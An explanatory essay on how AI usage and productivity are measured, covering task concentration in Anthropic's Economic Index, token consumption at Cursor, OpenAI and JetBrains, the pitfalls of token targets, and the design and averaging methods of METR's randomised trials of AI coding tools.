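Anthropic regularly publishes the Economic Index, an analysis of how people use its Claude models. A classifier matches each conversation to one of the thousands of work tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) covers a million conversations from August 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, and a million records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. The least-used 80% of task categories made up 12.7% of use on Claude.ai and 10.5% of business use, with Gini coefficients of 0.84 and 0.86 respectively.

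Appel and colleagues call these distributions power laws, but their plot includes only tasks with at least 0.1% of use. A lognormal fits the full set better. With σ = 2, it has a Gini coefficient of 0.84, and the bottom 80% of tasks account for 12.3% of use. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the top ten tasks made up 23% of Claude.ai use in August 2025, and that more than 3,000 tasks appeared in the data that November. For 3,000 tasks, the lognormal predicts a top-ten share of 24%, while a power law that matched the share of the bottom 80% would predict about 44%.

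Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, found that 5% of tasks accounted for 59% of conversations in the index's public data. That share is again closer to the lognormal (64%) than to the power law (74%). When use is this concentrated, a per-task average describes very few tasks.

Part of the concentration reflects how often people do each task. Programmers fix bugs far more often than anyone negotiates a circus contract, an example that Appel and colleagues give. They also suggest that using AI for a task requires several things together, such as a sufficiently capable model, access to a firm's internal data and perhaps a regulator's approval. If any one is missing, people may hardly use AI for that task. This resembles Shockley's explanation of why some researchers publish so much more than others, and it would also tend to produce a roughly lognormal distribution.

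The list of tasks also affects the result. O*NET describes programming in many overlapping ways, including two versions of "modify existing software to correct errors". Merging the overlapping entries would make use look more concentrated, and splitting a popular entry would make it look less so. A Gini coefficient for tasks is therefore meaningful mainly when compared with another based on the same list.

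### How the counting method affects the trend

Even with the same list, changes over time can be hard to interpret. The share of the ten most common tasks rose slowly on Claude.ai during 2025 and then fell. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) gives the latest figures:

| Share of the top ten tasks | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
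| Business use | no data | 28% | 32% | 33% |

The fall from 24% to 19% has several causes. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the February sample. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up and asked about sports, products and home maintenance. Programmers also moved work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose activity appears in the business data. This move makes Claude.ai use look more diverse even if the total amount of programming hasn't fallen.

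The top ten's share of business use rose by only one point, although we might expect the same move to make that use much more concentrated. The rise was small because Claude Code divides a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one separately. If a programmer fixes a bug in one long chat, the index counts one conversation, probably under correcting errors. If an agent fixes the same bug in 20 requests, the index counts the job 20 times, and may put some requests under analysing code, others under testing and others under writing documentation.

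Ranking tasks by number of messages can also give a different order from ranking them by number of users. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, classified 8.7 million ChatGPT messages from 973 organisations. For each type of task, they measured the share of active users who did it at least once a week and its share of all messages. Messages were more concentrated in a few types of task than users were. Many users did legal work and market research, for example, but these tasks accounted for relatively few messages. The share of users is more useful for deciding which features employees need, while the share of messages is better for estimating server load.

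Neither measure shows what the work is worth. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimated the value of Claude conversations as the hours saved times the local wage. In Anthropic's data, the model-estimated saving is 3.2 hours for a conversation about modifying software and 0.3 hours for one about answering a customer's question. A count of conversations treats the two as equal, although the first saves about 11 times as much time. Their estimate for all AI use in 86 countries is $2.7 trillion a year, but it ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion depending on how they scale up from Claude to the whole market.

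The number of tokens used tracks value somewhat better than the number of conversations does. In June, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to occupations and found that those in the best-paid third typically used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. But the relationship was noisy. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. Length is an imperfect guide to value, since a short answer about a drug interaction may be worth more than a long program that is never used.

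### Concentration across users

Cursor is a code editor with built-in coding agents. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of Cursor users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks in 2026. The average user in that group therefore consumed about 17 times as many tokens as the average user outside it. If token use is lognormal, these figures imply a σ of about 1.7 and a mean about four times the median.

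Cursor's most engaged users are much more likely than others to run agents in parallel. Of these users, 86.6% had started a new agent while another was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. For starting an agent while at least two others were running, the figures were 40.4% and 3.1%. Typing speed limits how much a person can use a chatbot, and running agents in parallel removes much of that limit.

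Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, varies widely among the company's own staff. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long Codex worked for each employee. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on the day examined in June 2026. An employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, because the study adds up the time of agents that run simultaneously. OpenAI staff face no limits on their use, so they are a poor guide to typical companies today.

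### Two averages for the same engineers

Johnston and colleagues also examined how far OpenAI's business customers had switched from ChatGPT to Codex. For each person, they calculated Codex's share of the output tokens (those a model writes) generated with the two products. This share averaged 26.8% across engineers, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined.

Both figures are correct. The first is the average of the engineers' individual percentages, so everyone counts equally. The second is one percentage calculated from everyone's tokens combined, so someone who generates 20 times as many tokens counts 20 times as much.

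A simplified case shows how large the difference between users must be. Suppose that 73 of 100 engineers use only ChatGPT and the other 27 use only Codex. The average engineer's Codex share is then 27%. For Codex to produce 88% of all tokens, each Codex user must generate about 20 times as many tokens as each ChatGPT user. Among legal staff, the average user's Codex share was 1.9% and Codex's share of all tokens was 17.6%, which gives a ratio of about 11 by the same calculation. Real users often use both products, so these ratios are only illustrative.

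The 26.8% figure is better for judging whether the typical engineer has changed how they work, and most have not. The 88.3% figure is better for deciding which product needs more computing capacity, but on its own it would suggest that engineers had almost abandoned ChatGPT. The 26.8% figure alone would make Codex look like a minor product.

The gap is even wider for people with personal accounts. Fewer than 1% of them had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex generated 16.5% of the whole group's output tokens.

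### Do heavier users produce more?

None of these figures measures what people produced. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) linked token use to output at JetBrains, which makes programming tools and had about 2,600 employees. They followed 404 engineers for five weeks in June to August 2026, using the company's records of every call to a coding agent. They measured output by commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program's code. An engineer's median active week had eight commits.

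The engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens over the five weeks as the engineer at the 10th. Very light users account for more of this gap than very heavy ones. The 90th-percentile engineer used 4.3 times as many tokens as the median engineer, who used about 17 times as many as the 10th-percentile engineer.

The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, and the heaviest tenth for about 45%. The heaviest tenth's share was higher at Cursor, at nearly two-thirds, probably because Cursor's customers are more varied than engineers at a single company.

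Agarwal and colleagues then compared each engineer's weeks with one another. This removes lasting differences between people, such as their role or how often they like to commit. It also lets the researchers adjust for anything that affected everyone in the same week, such as a new model.

When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 25%, so the relationship is probably modest rather than proportional. Conversely, in weeks when an engineer made twice as many commits as usual, they used only about 20% more tokens.

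Comparing different engineers gave a similar answer. Those who used twice as many tokens as their colleagues made about 8% more commits.

Weeks with similar output could also differ widely in token use. The researchers sorted all the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, token use at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times that at the 10th. Four measures of coding activity, including commits and lines changed, predicted 38% of the variation in token use between engineers and only 13% of the variation from week to week. Job role and team did not help predict token use for engineers whose data had not been used to fit the model.

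Poor measurement could explain some of this weakness. One engineer may put a day's work into a single commit while another makes ten, which would hide part of any relationship. Agarwal and colleagues used lines of code changed to correct for this noise in the commit counts. Twice the output was then associated with about 40% more tokens, instead of 20%. They also checked whether commits came long after the agent work behind them. The link was strongest on the same day and had vanished after about four working days, so weekly totals should cover most of the delay.

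Earlier studies found a similar pattern. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that spending ten times as much on tokens was associated with about 40% more output in one vendor's data and twice as much output in another's. At JetBrains, a tenfold increase in a given engineer's token spending was associated with about 35% more output.

Coding agents could still be useful despite these results, because an engineer may gain a lot from starting to use an agent and much less from doubling their use afterwards. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed employees over a longer period and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. They also identified limited attention as one reason for diminishing returns. Even among Anthropic's non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week.

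### What the other tokens paid for

Up to about two-fifths of the tokens at JetBrains did not vary with the number of commits. This is an upper limit on the share unrelated to the week's code, because it includes the tokens needed to use an agent at all. The lower limit is 3%, which counts only tokens from relatively heavy weeks with no commits.

An anonymous survey at the company suggests where some of these tokens went. Technical staff evaluated the coding agents they had used in the past week. In 89% of the evaluations, they had used the agent for something other than coding, while 63% mentioned coding. About half mentioned analysing data, 44% research and 39% planning. Such work can be valuable without producing a commit. For example, an engineer who uses an agent to find out that a planned feature won't work may save the company months of work, but the company's records would show token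 use with no output.

Respondents were also asked what had wasted their time, and 49% of those who gave a substantive answer mentioned wrong or low-quality output. AI use can also take up other people's time. More than half of those who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took up an average of 1.6 hours a week.

In the typical evaluation, the respondent reported saving ten hours in the past week. Such estimates can be wrong. In a trial by the research organisation METR, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether the people who reported the largest savings had used the most tokens or made the most commits.

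The study's commit counts also leave out code review, design and code quality, which may take up much of senior engineers' time. The engineers chose how much to use agents and may have turned to them for their hardest problems. In that case, the agents could have helped a lot in weeks that still ended with few commits. Five weeks is also too short to see whether a prototype led to a successful product.

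JetBrains makes AI coding tools, so it is not a typical employer, and some of the recorded use may have been testing. Another 178 engineers had no recorded agent use, and the main analysis left them out. In the weeks before the study, they had made more commits than the agent users (a median of 65 against 52), although the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence is therefore strong that token use was a poor measure of commits at this company, but much weaker on whether the heaviest users created more value, because nobody measured value.

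### What usage counts can support

Total tokens are the right measure for planning computing capacity, because the servers must process every token, whoever sends it. The number of users is a poor substitute. Cursor's load would fall by about 5% if it lost a random 5% of its users, but by far more if it lost the heaviest 5%.

A small pilot also gives a poor forecast. If use per person is lognormal with σ = 1.7, the average from a 50-person pilot would have a standard error of nearly 60% of the mean. Reducing that to 10% would take about 1,700 people. A company about to give an agent to all its engineers should therefore set aside a reserve, or expand access in stages and update the forecast.

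Tokens are a natural basis for billing because they are closely related to what the provider pays to run the model. Flat subscriptions are riskier for the provider because heavy users can cost far more than they pay. If the price equals the average cost per user, costs are proportional to tokens, and use is as concentrated as at Cursor, users in the top 10% cost an average of 6.6 times what they pay, and the other 90% cost about 38% of what they pay. The provider then breaks even only while enough light users keep subscribing.

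Within a company, past token use can help set budgets. At JetBrains, total use over five weeks ranked engineers consistently, so a manager could predict who would need the largest allowance. A single week's use was much less reliable. The manager would also have to revise the budget after a new model came out. One was released during the study, and engineers used about 45% more tokens in weeks when they used only that model than in weeks without it, for the same number of commits.

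Cutting the budget is harder because a cap on each person mostly affects the heaviest users, whose tokens were the most closely tied to output. An estimated 36% of the heaviest third's tokens did not vary with commits, compared with just over half for everyone else. Making each call cheaper may be better. The median call at JetBrains sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it received, since agents repeatedly resend earlier parts of a session. Reusing stored context or sending routine requests to a cheaper model could reduce the bill without limiting anyone's work.

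For product design, it helps to count users and tokens separately. A feature for managing several agents at once might affect most of Cursor's tokens but be irrelevant to most of its users. A simpler way to start a first task could help many more people but have little effect on total token use. A company that looked only at tokens would design for its heaviest users and overlook everyone else.

Measures of adoption depend heavily on how much use counts as adoption. In April 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge called Google's use of AI shallow. Google replied that 40,000 of its staff used agents every week, and Yegge proposed a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both sides could be right, because many people can use agents a little while few use them a lot. They suggest reporting both the number of weekly users and the share of engineers who use agents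 on most working days. The second measure doesn't rise just because a new model needs more tokens.

### Why token targets for staff fail

Some companies have nevertheless treated token use as a sign of good work. Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets. Agarwal and colleagues report that executives at Nvidia and Meta expect a good engineer's token bill to equal a large part of their pay. A Meta employee built a dashboard where colleagues competed to be the top user. The dashboard came down after press coverage.

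Engineers can easily meet a usage target without doing any useful work. They can keep a long session open so that every request resends its whole history, or ask several agents to do the same task and discard most of the results. Reports that engineers were inflating their use led Amazon to close a usage leaderboard and Meta to tell engineers that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact. These reports are anecdotal, so nobody knows how common the practice was.

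Token counts would be a poor measure of performance even if nobody inflated them. JetBrains had no target for token use, and engineers with similar output still differed enormously in how many tokens they used. A manager who ranked them by tokens would mostly be ranking their habits, and would penalise someone who solves a problem with one well-chosen request or spends the week reviewing code that colleagues' agents wrote.

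Extra tokens can still be a good investment despite their weak relationship with commits, because tokens may cost much less than the engineer. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and uses $10,000 worth of tokens. Doubling the tokens would raise the total cost by about 5%, which would be worthwhile if it caused a 10% increase in commits of the same value. But if the engineer already used $100,000 worth, doubling the tokens would raise the total cost by 33% for the same 10% increase. A token-spending target set at a large share of salary is therefore much harder to justify than a modest increase from a low level.

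Even the modest case depends on the extra tokens causing the extra commits. Engineers at JetBrains may have used more tokens because they had more work to do. If so, a target would raise the bill without raising output. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen teams larger budgets, with no requirement to spend them, and comparing their output with that of other teams.

Dividing tokens by commits doesn't solve the problem. In a week when an engineer's commits double, their token use rises by only about 20%, so their tokens per commit fall by about 40% and they look more efficient simply because they committed more. Commits written by hand add no tokens, so they also lower the ratio, while agent work that ends in a decision instead of a commit counts as waste. The ratio doesn't reliably identify the least efficient engineers either. Of the 34 engineers with the most tokens per commit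 in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were also in the top tenth in even-numbered weeks.

A target for output doesn't directly reward token use, but it can be expensive. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of a company that told its engineers to double the code changes they merged. The engineers did so, but spending on tokens rose at least twentyfold. Whether this was worthwhile depends on what the additional changes did for customers, which a count of merged changes doesn't measure.

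Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording which task each agent session served, so that a company can compare the session's cost with the task's eventual outcome. The company could then compare engineers' token use on similar tasks and give credit for a prototype that prevented a bad decision. It could also record work that people would otherwise have skipped, which respondents reported in 58% of the coding-agent evaluations at JetBrains. Such work might greatly increase the value of someone's output, or it might not have been worth doing.

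## METR's trials of AI coding tools

We can't tell from the JetBrains records whether extra tokens caused extra commits, because engineers chose when to use an agent. A randomised trial removes that choice. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has run two such trials with open-source developers. In the first, tasks took longer when developers could use AI. The second suggested that AI made work faster, but many developers left out the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

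### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the first trial, which recruited 16 experienced developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI.

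The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but they could work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

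Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The slowdown seemed larger on the kinds of task they knew best, where AI could help least.

The developers reported their own times, but this probably didn't distort the result much. On the tasks with usable recordings, the length of the recordings implied a 25% slowdown and the reported times implied 24%. The small number of developers is a bigger limitation. The confidence interval for the slowdown already began at only 2%, and it became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues allowed for chance in who took part. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown.

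The evidence is also about old models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 this was about an hour. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

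### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, by which time more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 were new. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, including some projects that were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

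| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A change of −18% is a speed uplift of 1.22, meaning that AI cut the time these tasks took by a factor of 1.22. For the new developers, the uplift is 1.04. Both later intervals include zero, so these data alone don't establish that AI saved any time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless refers to "material acceleration" from recent models. That judgement depends heavily on what developers told METR and on the likely direction of the errors in the data.

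The main error comes from which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join a trial in which they would have to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. 30% to 50% of the developers METR (2026) surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others submitted such tasks but didn't complete them if they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

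Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and logs an hour for each task, the trial records three hours of work instead of one. METR considered this problem less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but it will matter more as people run more agents at once.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the real speed-up for these developers. The gap between the estimates and the real speed-up depends on how much time AI would have saved on the missing work, and on how METR averages the trial's results.

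### Average ratios and total hours

In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that would take one hour each without AI and one that would take 40 hours. With AI, each short task takes 20% longer, but the long one takes ten hours. Total time falls from 49 hours to 20.8, a reduction of 58%.

Now express each task as a ratio of its time with AI to its time without. Nine ratios are 1.2 and one is 0.25. Their geometric mean, found by multiplying all ten and taking the tenth root, is

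(1.2⁹ × 0.25)^(1/10) = 1.03

Measured by total hours, AI slows the developer down by 3%. The ordinary mean of the ratios gives a slowdown of about 10%, and the median gives 20%. As with the two figures for engineers' use of Codex, the results differ because only the total gives the largest cases more weight. An employer who wants to know how many hours AI will save needs the change in total hours.

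METR's estimate is closest to the geometric mean. For the first trial, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + d × log(forecast time without AI)

The forecast adjusts for each task's difficulty. The number b is the average difference in log time between the two groups, and the reported effect is e^b − 1, or 19%. Exponentiating an average of logarithms gives a geometric mean, so e^b is the ratio of the two groups' geometric mean times for tasks with similar forecasts.

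METR said it aimed to estimate the ratio of average times, which would capture total hours. The equation also estimates this ratio if AI multiplies every task's time by the same factor, apart from random variation that AI doesn't affect. The invented example doesn't meet this condition, because AI lengthens most of the tasks and greatly shortens one.

In the actual 2025 data, the two measures roughly agree. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be harder, with forecast times about 9% longer. After adjusting for that, the slowdown is a little over 20%, close to the 19% from the equation. There is no sign that there were a few large savings that the average didn't reflect.

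But the trial was unlikely to contain any savings that large. METR had asked developers to provide tasks of up to two hours and to split longer ones where possible. The standard deviation of the forecast times was only about 0.6 times their mean. If the times were lognormal, the longest 1% of tasks would have made up about 4% of the hours, so no single task could have affected the total much.

Splitting a large task can bring the two measures closer together. If the developer in the example divided the 40-hour task into 20 two-hour tasks, and each took half an hour with AI, the geometric mean of all 29 ratios would show a 59% reduction. That is almost the same as the fall in total hours, because the large project would now count 20 times. However, this works only if AI still saves as much time when the task is split. An agent that can rebuild a whole component in one run may save much less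 when the developer has to write every second piece by hand.

### What the withheld tasks hide

If the developer in the example keeps the 40-hour task out of the trial, the researchers see only nine tasks, each of which took 20% longer with AI. The mean, the median, the geometric mean and the total all show a 20% slowdown, even though AI would cut the developer's total working time by 58%. Changing the formula can't fix this, because the data don't include the task with the largest saving.

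METR points out that the missing work seems to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. This is more reassuring for the geometric mean than for total hours. In the example, adding back the one task in ten that is missing changes the geometric mean from a 20% slowdown to a 3% slowdown, but the total from 20% more hours to 58% fewer. If savings are heavy-tailed, most of the benefit may come from the few tasks that developers have the strongest reason to withhold.

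Nobody has measured whether real savings are this concentrated. The developers withheld tasks because of what they expected from AI, and in the first trial their expectations were much too optimistic. They were better at judging which tasks AI would help more. AI caused no slowdown on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings (at least 33% of the time a task would take), and the slowdown was greater on tasks with smaller forecast savings. So the withheld tasks probably included many on which AI would have helped more than usual, though perhaps by less than the developers thought.

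Developers missing from the trial cause a similar problem. Those who have reorganised all their work around agents have the most to lose from giving them up for half of their tasks, and may also benefit the most from using them. The trial therefore has the least data on the users who could show how large the benefits can get.

### A search for larger savings

The blogger TFD reanalysed METR's published data to find out how much the time savings varied. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI cut task times by about 6% across the whole sample. The estimated saving was 12% for tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest.

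The difference is weak evidence that developers can tell which tasks suit AI. TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold after trying other ways of dividing the tasks, partly because it made the gap larger. Tasks with a forecast saving of an hour also tend to be long, so the result may partly reflect task length.

TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the largest reduction was 25%. These estimates are very noisy because each developer did only about 14 tasks. To reduce the noise, TFD's method pulls the estimates towards the average, so it may understate how much developers differ. However, the highest of 57 noisy estimates is often partly due to luck.

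To allow roughly for selection, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that their effects were near the high end of those in the data. This raised the overall estimate to a 20% reduction. Fairly modest assumptions can therefore more than triple the 6% figure. But the exercise can't establish how large the true effect is, as TFD acknowledges, and 20% is not an upper limit. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two is a 90% reduction, far larger than the average for any group or developer in the reanalysis.

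### The case for the average effect

An average over randomly assigned tasks is still a useful check on anecdotes. A developer will remember the day AI finished a week's work, but may not notice spending ten extra minutes correcting its code on each of 50 other tasks, which adds up to more than eight hours. In the first trial, developers thought AI had saved them time, but their measured times were longer with it. Anyone who dismisses a disappointing average because of a few big successes should have to show that those successes outweigh the losses.

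Looking for the people or tasks with the largest gains can also produce false discoveries. In the first trial, the only developer who appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked about 25% faster with AI. This suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a speed-up. After publication, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks reduced the estimated speed-up for the experienced group to about zero.

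Averaging logarithms also gives a more precise answer from a small trial. Suppose AI cuts the length of every project by 20%, and project lengths are lognormal with σ = 1. Researchers who compare average hours need about 540 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. If they compare average logarithms, they need about 315. With σ = 2, the numbers are roughly 17,000 and 1,260. With a few hundred tasks, METR could hardly have measured the effect on total hours for projects of very unequal length.

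The average effect is therefore a reasonable measure for a company that wants help with a steady stream of similar fixes. It is much less useful for a team whose value depends on a few large projects, especially if the trial excluded projects of that kind.

### Newer measurements

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In a November 2026 pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour performance of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

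METR chose the task, so participants couldn't withhold it. But the 1.8 figure compares two models and doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. A single task also can't show how gains vary between tasks, and optimising a script has an unusually clear measure of success. If Fable 5's advantage is much larger on some kinds of work and absent on others, this design would need many more tasks to show it.

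METR has also studied how people use AI coding tools outside randomised trials. In February 2026 it estimated an upper bound on the productivity gain from Claude Code, using 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff's work with the tool. Transcripts include the long and ambitious jobs that developers would keep out of a trial, but they don't show how long those jobs would have taken without the agent, or whether anyone would have done them at all.

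METR also examined a whole company, Anthropic, in an 11-week study. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Unlike a trial of two-hour tasks, a company-wide estimate includes large successes as well as wasted effort, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

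### A better trial

A trial that measured whole projects would come closer to what employers want to know, because faster coding doesn't necessarily mean that a company finishes more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms, comparing changes at those that had adopted AI coding tools with changes at those that had not yet adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but output rose by less. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so part of the time saved in writing code was spent checking it. A trial that stops when a developer finishes a task can miss much of this extra work, since colleagues often do it.

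Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a similar trial in research. Anthropic randomly gave 400 social scientists two months of access to Claude Code and compared them with a control group. After six months, those given access had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had no commercial reason to understate the effect on papers. However, six months is a short time to finish a study, and the extra projects might still lead to papers later.

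Randomising people instead of tasks stops participants from steering their best tasks away from the trial, but it doesn't remove the selection effect. Anthropic recruited only researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents, which left out those who had been keenest to use them. Those earlier adopters produced more research than non-adopters, although they may have been more productive to begin with. The control group could also use AI, and 25% of them used it for data cleaning, compared with 34% of those with free access. The average effect of offering free access therefore includes many people whose use of AI for a given purpose would have been the same without it. METR notes that randomising developers instead of tasks would make refusals a bigger problem and require a larger trial to detect the same effect.

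Researchers could also sample tasks by importance, for example by making each task's chance of selection proportional to its forecast hours. In the ten-task example, 82% of draws would then be the 40-hour task, and the plain average of the ratios would be 0.82 × 0.25 + 0.18 × 1.2 = 0.42, which matches the 58% fall in total hours. In a real trial nobody does the same task twice, so researchers would divide each task's actual time by its forecast and compare the average between the two groups. They could also sample by forecast value instead of forecast hours, though forecasts of value would be harder to check.

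This works only if developers list all of their planned work before the draw, including anything they refuse to submit. The researchers could then report what share of the planned hours the trial covered. They could also encourage developers to submit more by giving each task a 90% chance of being done with AI. A developer might accept a 10% chance of having to do a 20-hour task by hand but refuse a 50% chance. However, the trial would then need about 2.8 times as many tasks to be as precise as one with an even split.

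Finally, the results should include the spread of the effects as well as the mean. Becker and colleagues did some of this in the first trial, finding that AI slowed down 75% of the developers and that task times were longer with AI at nearly every point in the distribution. Comparing the two distributions doesn't show the saving on any particular task, because each task appears in only one group. But researchers can estimate savings separately for short and long tasks, and for tasks with small and large forecast gains, if they choose these categories in advance and recruit enough developers to fill them. They could then report how many of the hours saved came from the 10% of tasks with the largest forecast gains.

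## From time saved to value produced in AI-assisted research

METR's trials timed developers on tasks they had already planned. But AI also changes which tasks people choose, and saving a lot of time on a task is worth little if the task hardly matters. Anthropic's staff are a well-documented case. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

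Lines of code, like token counts, measure volume and are a poor guide to value. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. The figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code, so it doesn't show how much the median engineer's output rose.

### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026, METR distinguished three things people may mean when they say that AI has made them more productive:

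- Uplift on old tasks is the speed uplift on the tasks someone would do if they had no AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the speed uplift on the tasks they choose once they have AI, including any they still do by hand.
- Uplift in value is the factor by which the worth of their output rises, after they have changed which tasks they do.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so the day now yields four documents and eight code changes.

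The old list of tasks took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. The new list takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. The uplift in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, a formula METR uses for illustration, value rises 41%, from 4 to 5.66.

The measures rank in this order because the engineer chose both lists. With AI, they could have produced a third more of everything on the old list. They chose four documents and eight code changes instead, so this new list must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Without AI, they could have produced two thirds of the new list in eight hours. They preferred the old list, so it must be worth at least two thirds of the new one, which means the new list is worth at most 50% more. Economists have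 used the same argument since the 1920s to calculate upper and lower bounds on changes in the cost of living.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the ranking under two main assumptions, that people divide their time to get the most value and that doing twice as much of everything doubles the value. The proof also requires that people know how much AI speeds up each task. If an engineer overrates AI, or uses it mainly to learn for later, the ranking can reverse.

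In METR's more extreme example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. Under the same formula for value, the engineer again spends half the day on each task. They produce four documents and 0.8 code changes without AI, and four of each with it.

| Speed-up on code changes | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
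|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times | +67% | +124% | +200% |

The measures are further apart here because the mix of work has changed more. The number of code changes has risen fivefold, while value has slightly more than doubled.

### Tasks that AI makes cheap

The speedup from AI and the value of the work can differ most on tasks that people would never have done by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it so easy. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Such an app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, but this person had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that the apps weren't worth months of effort.

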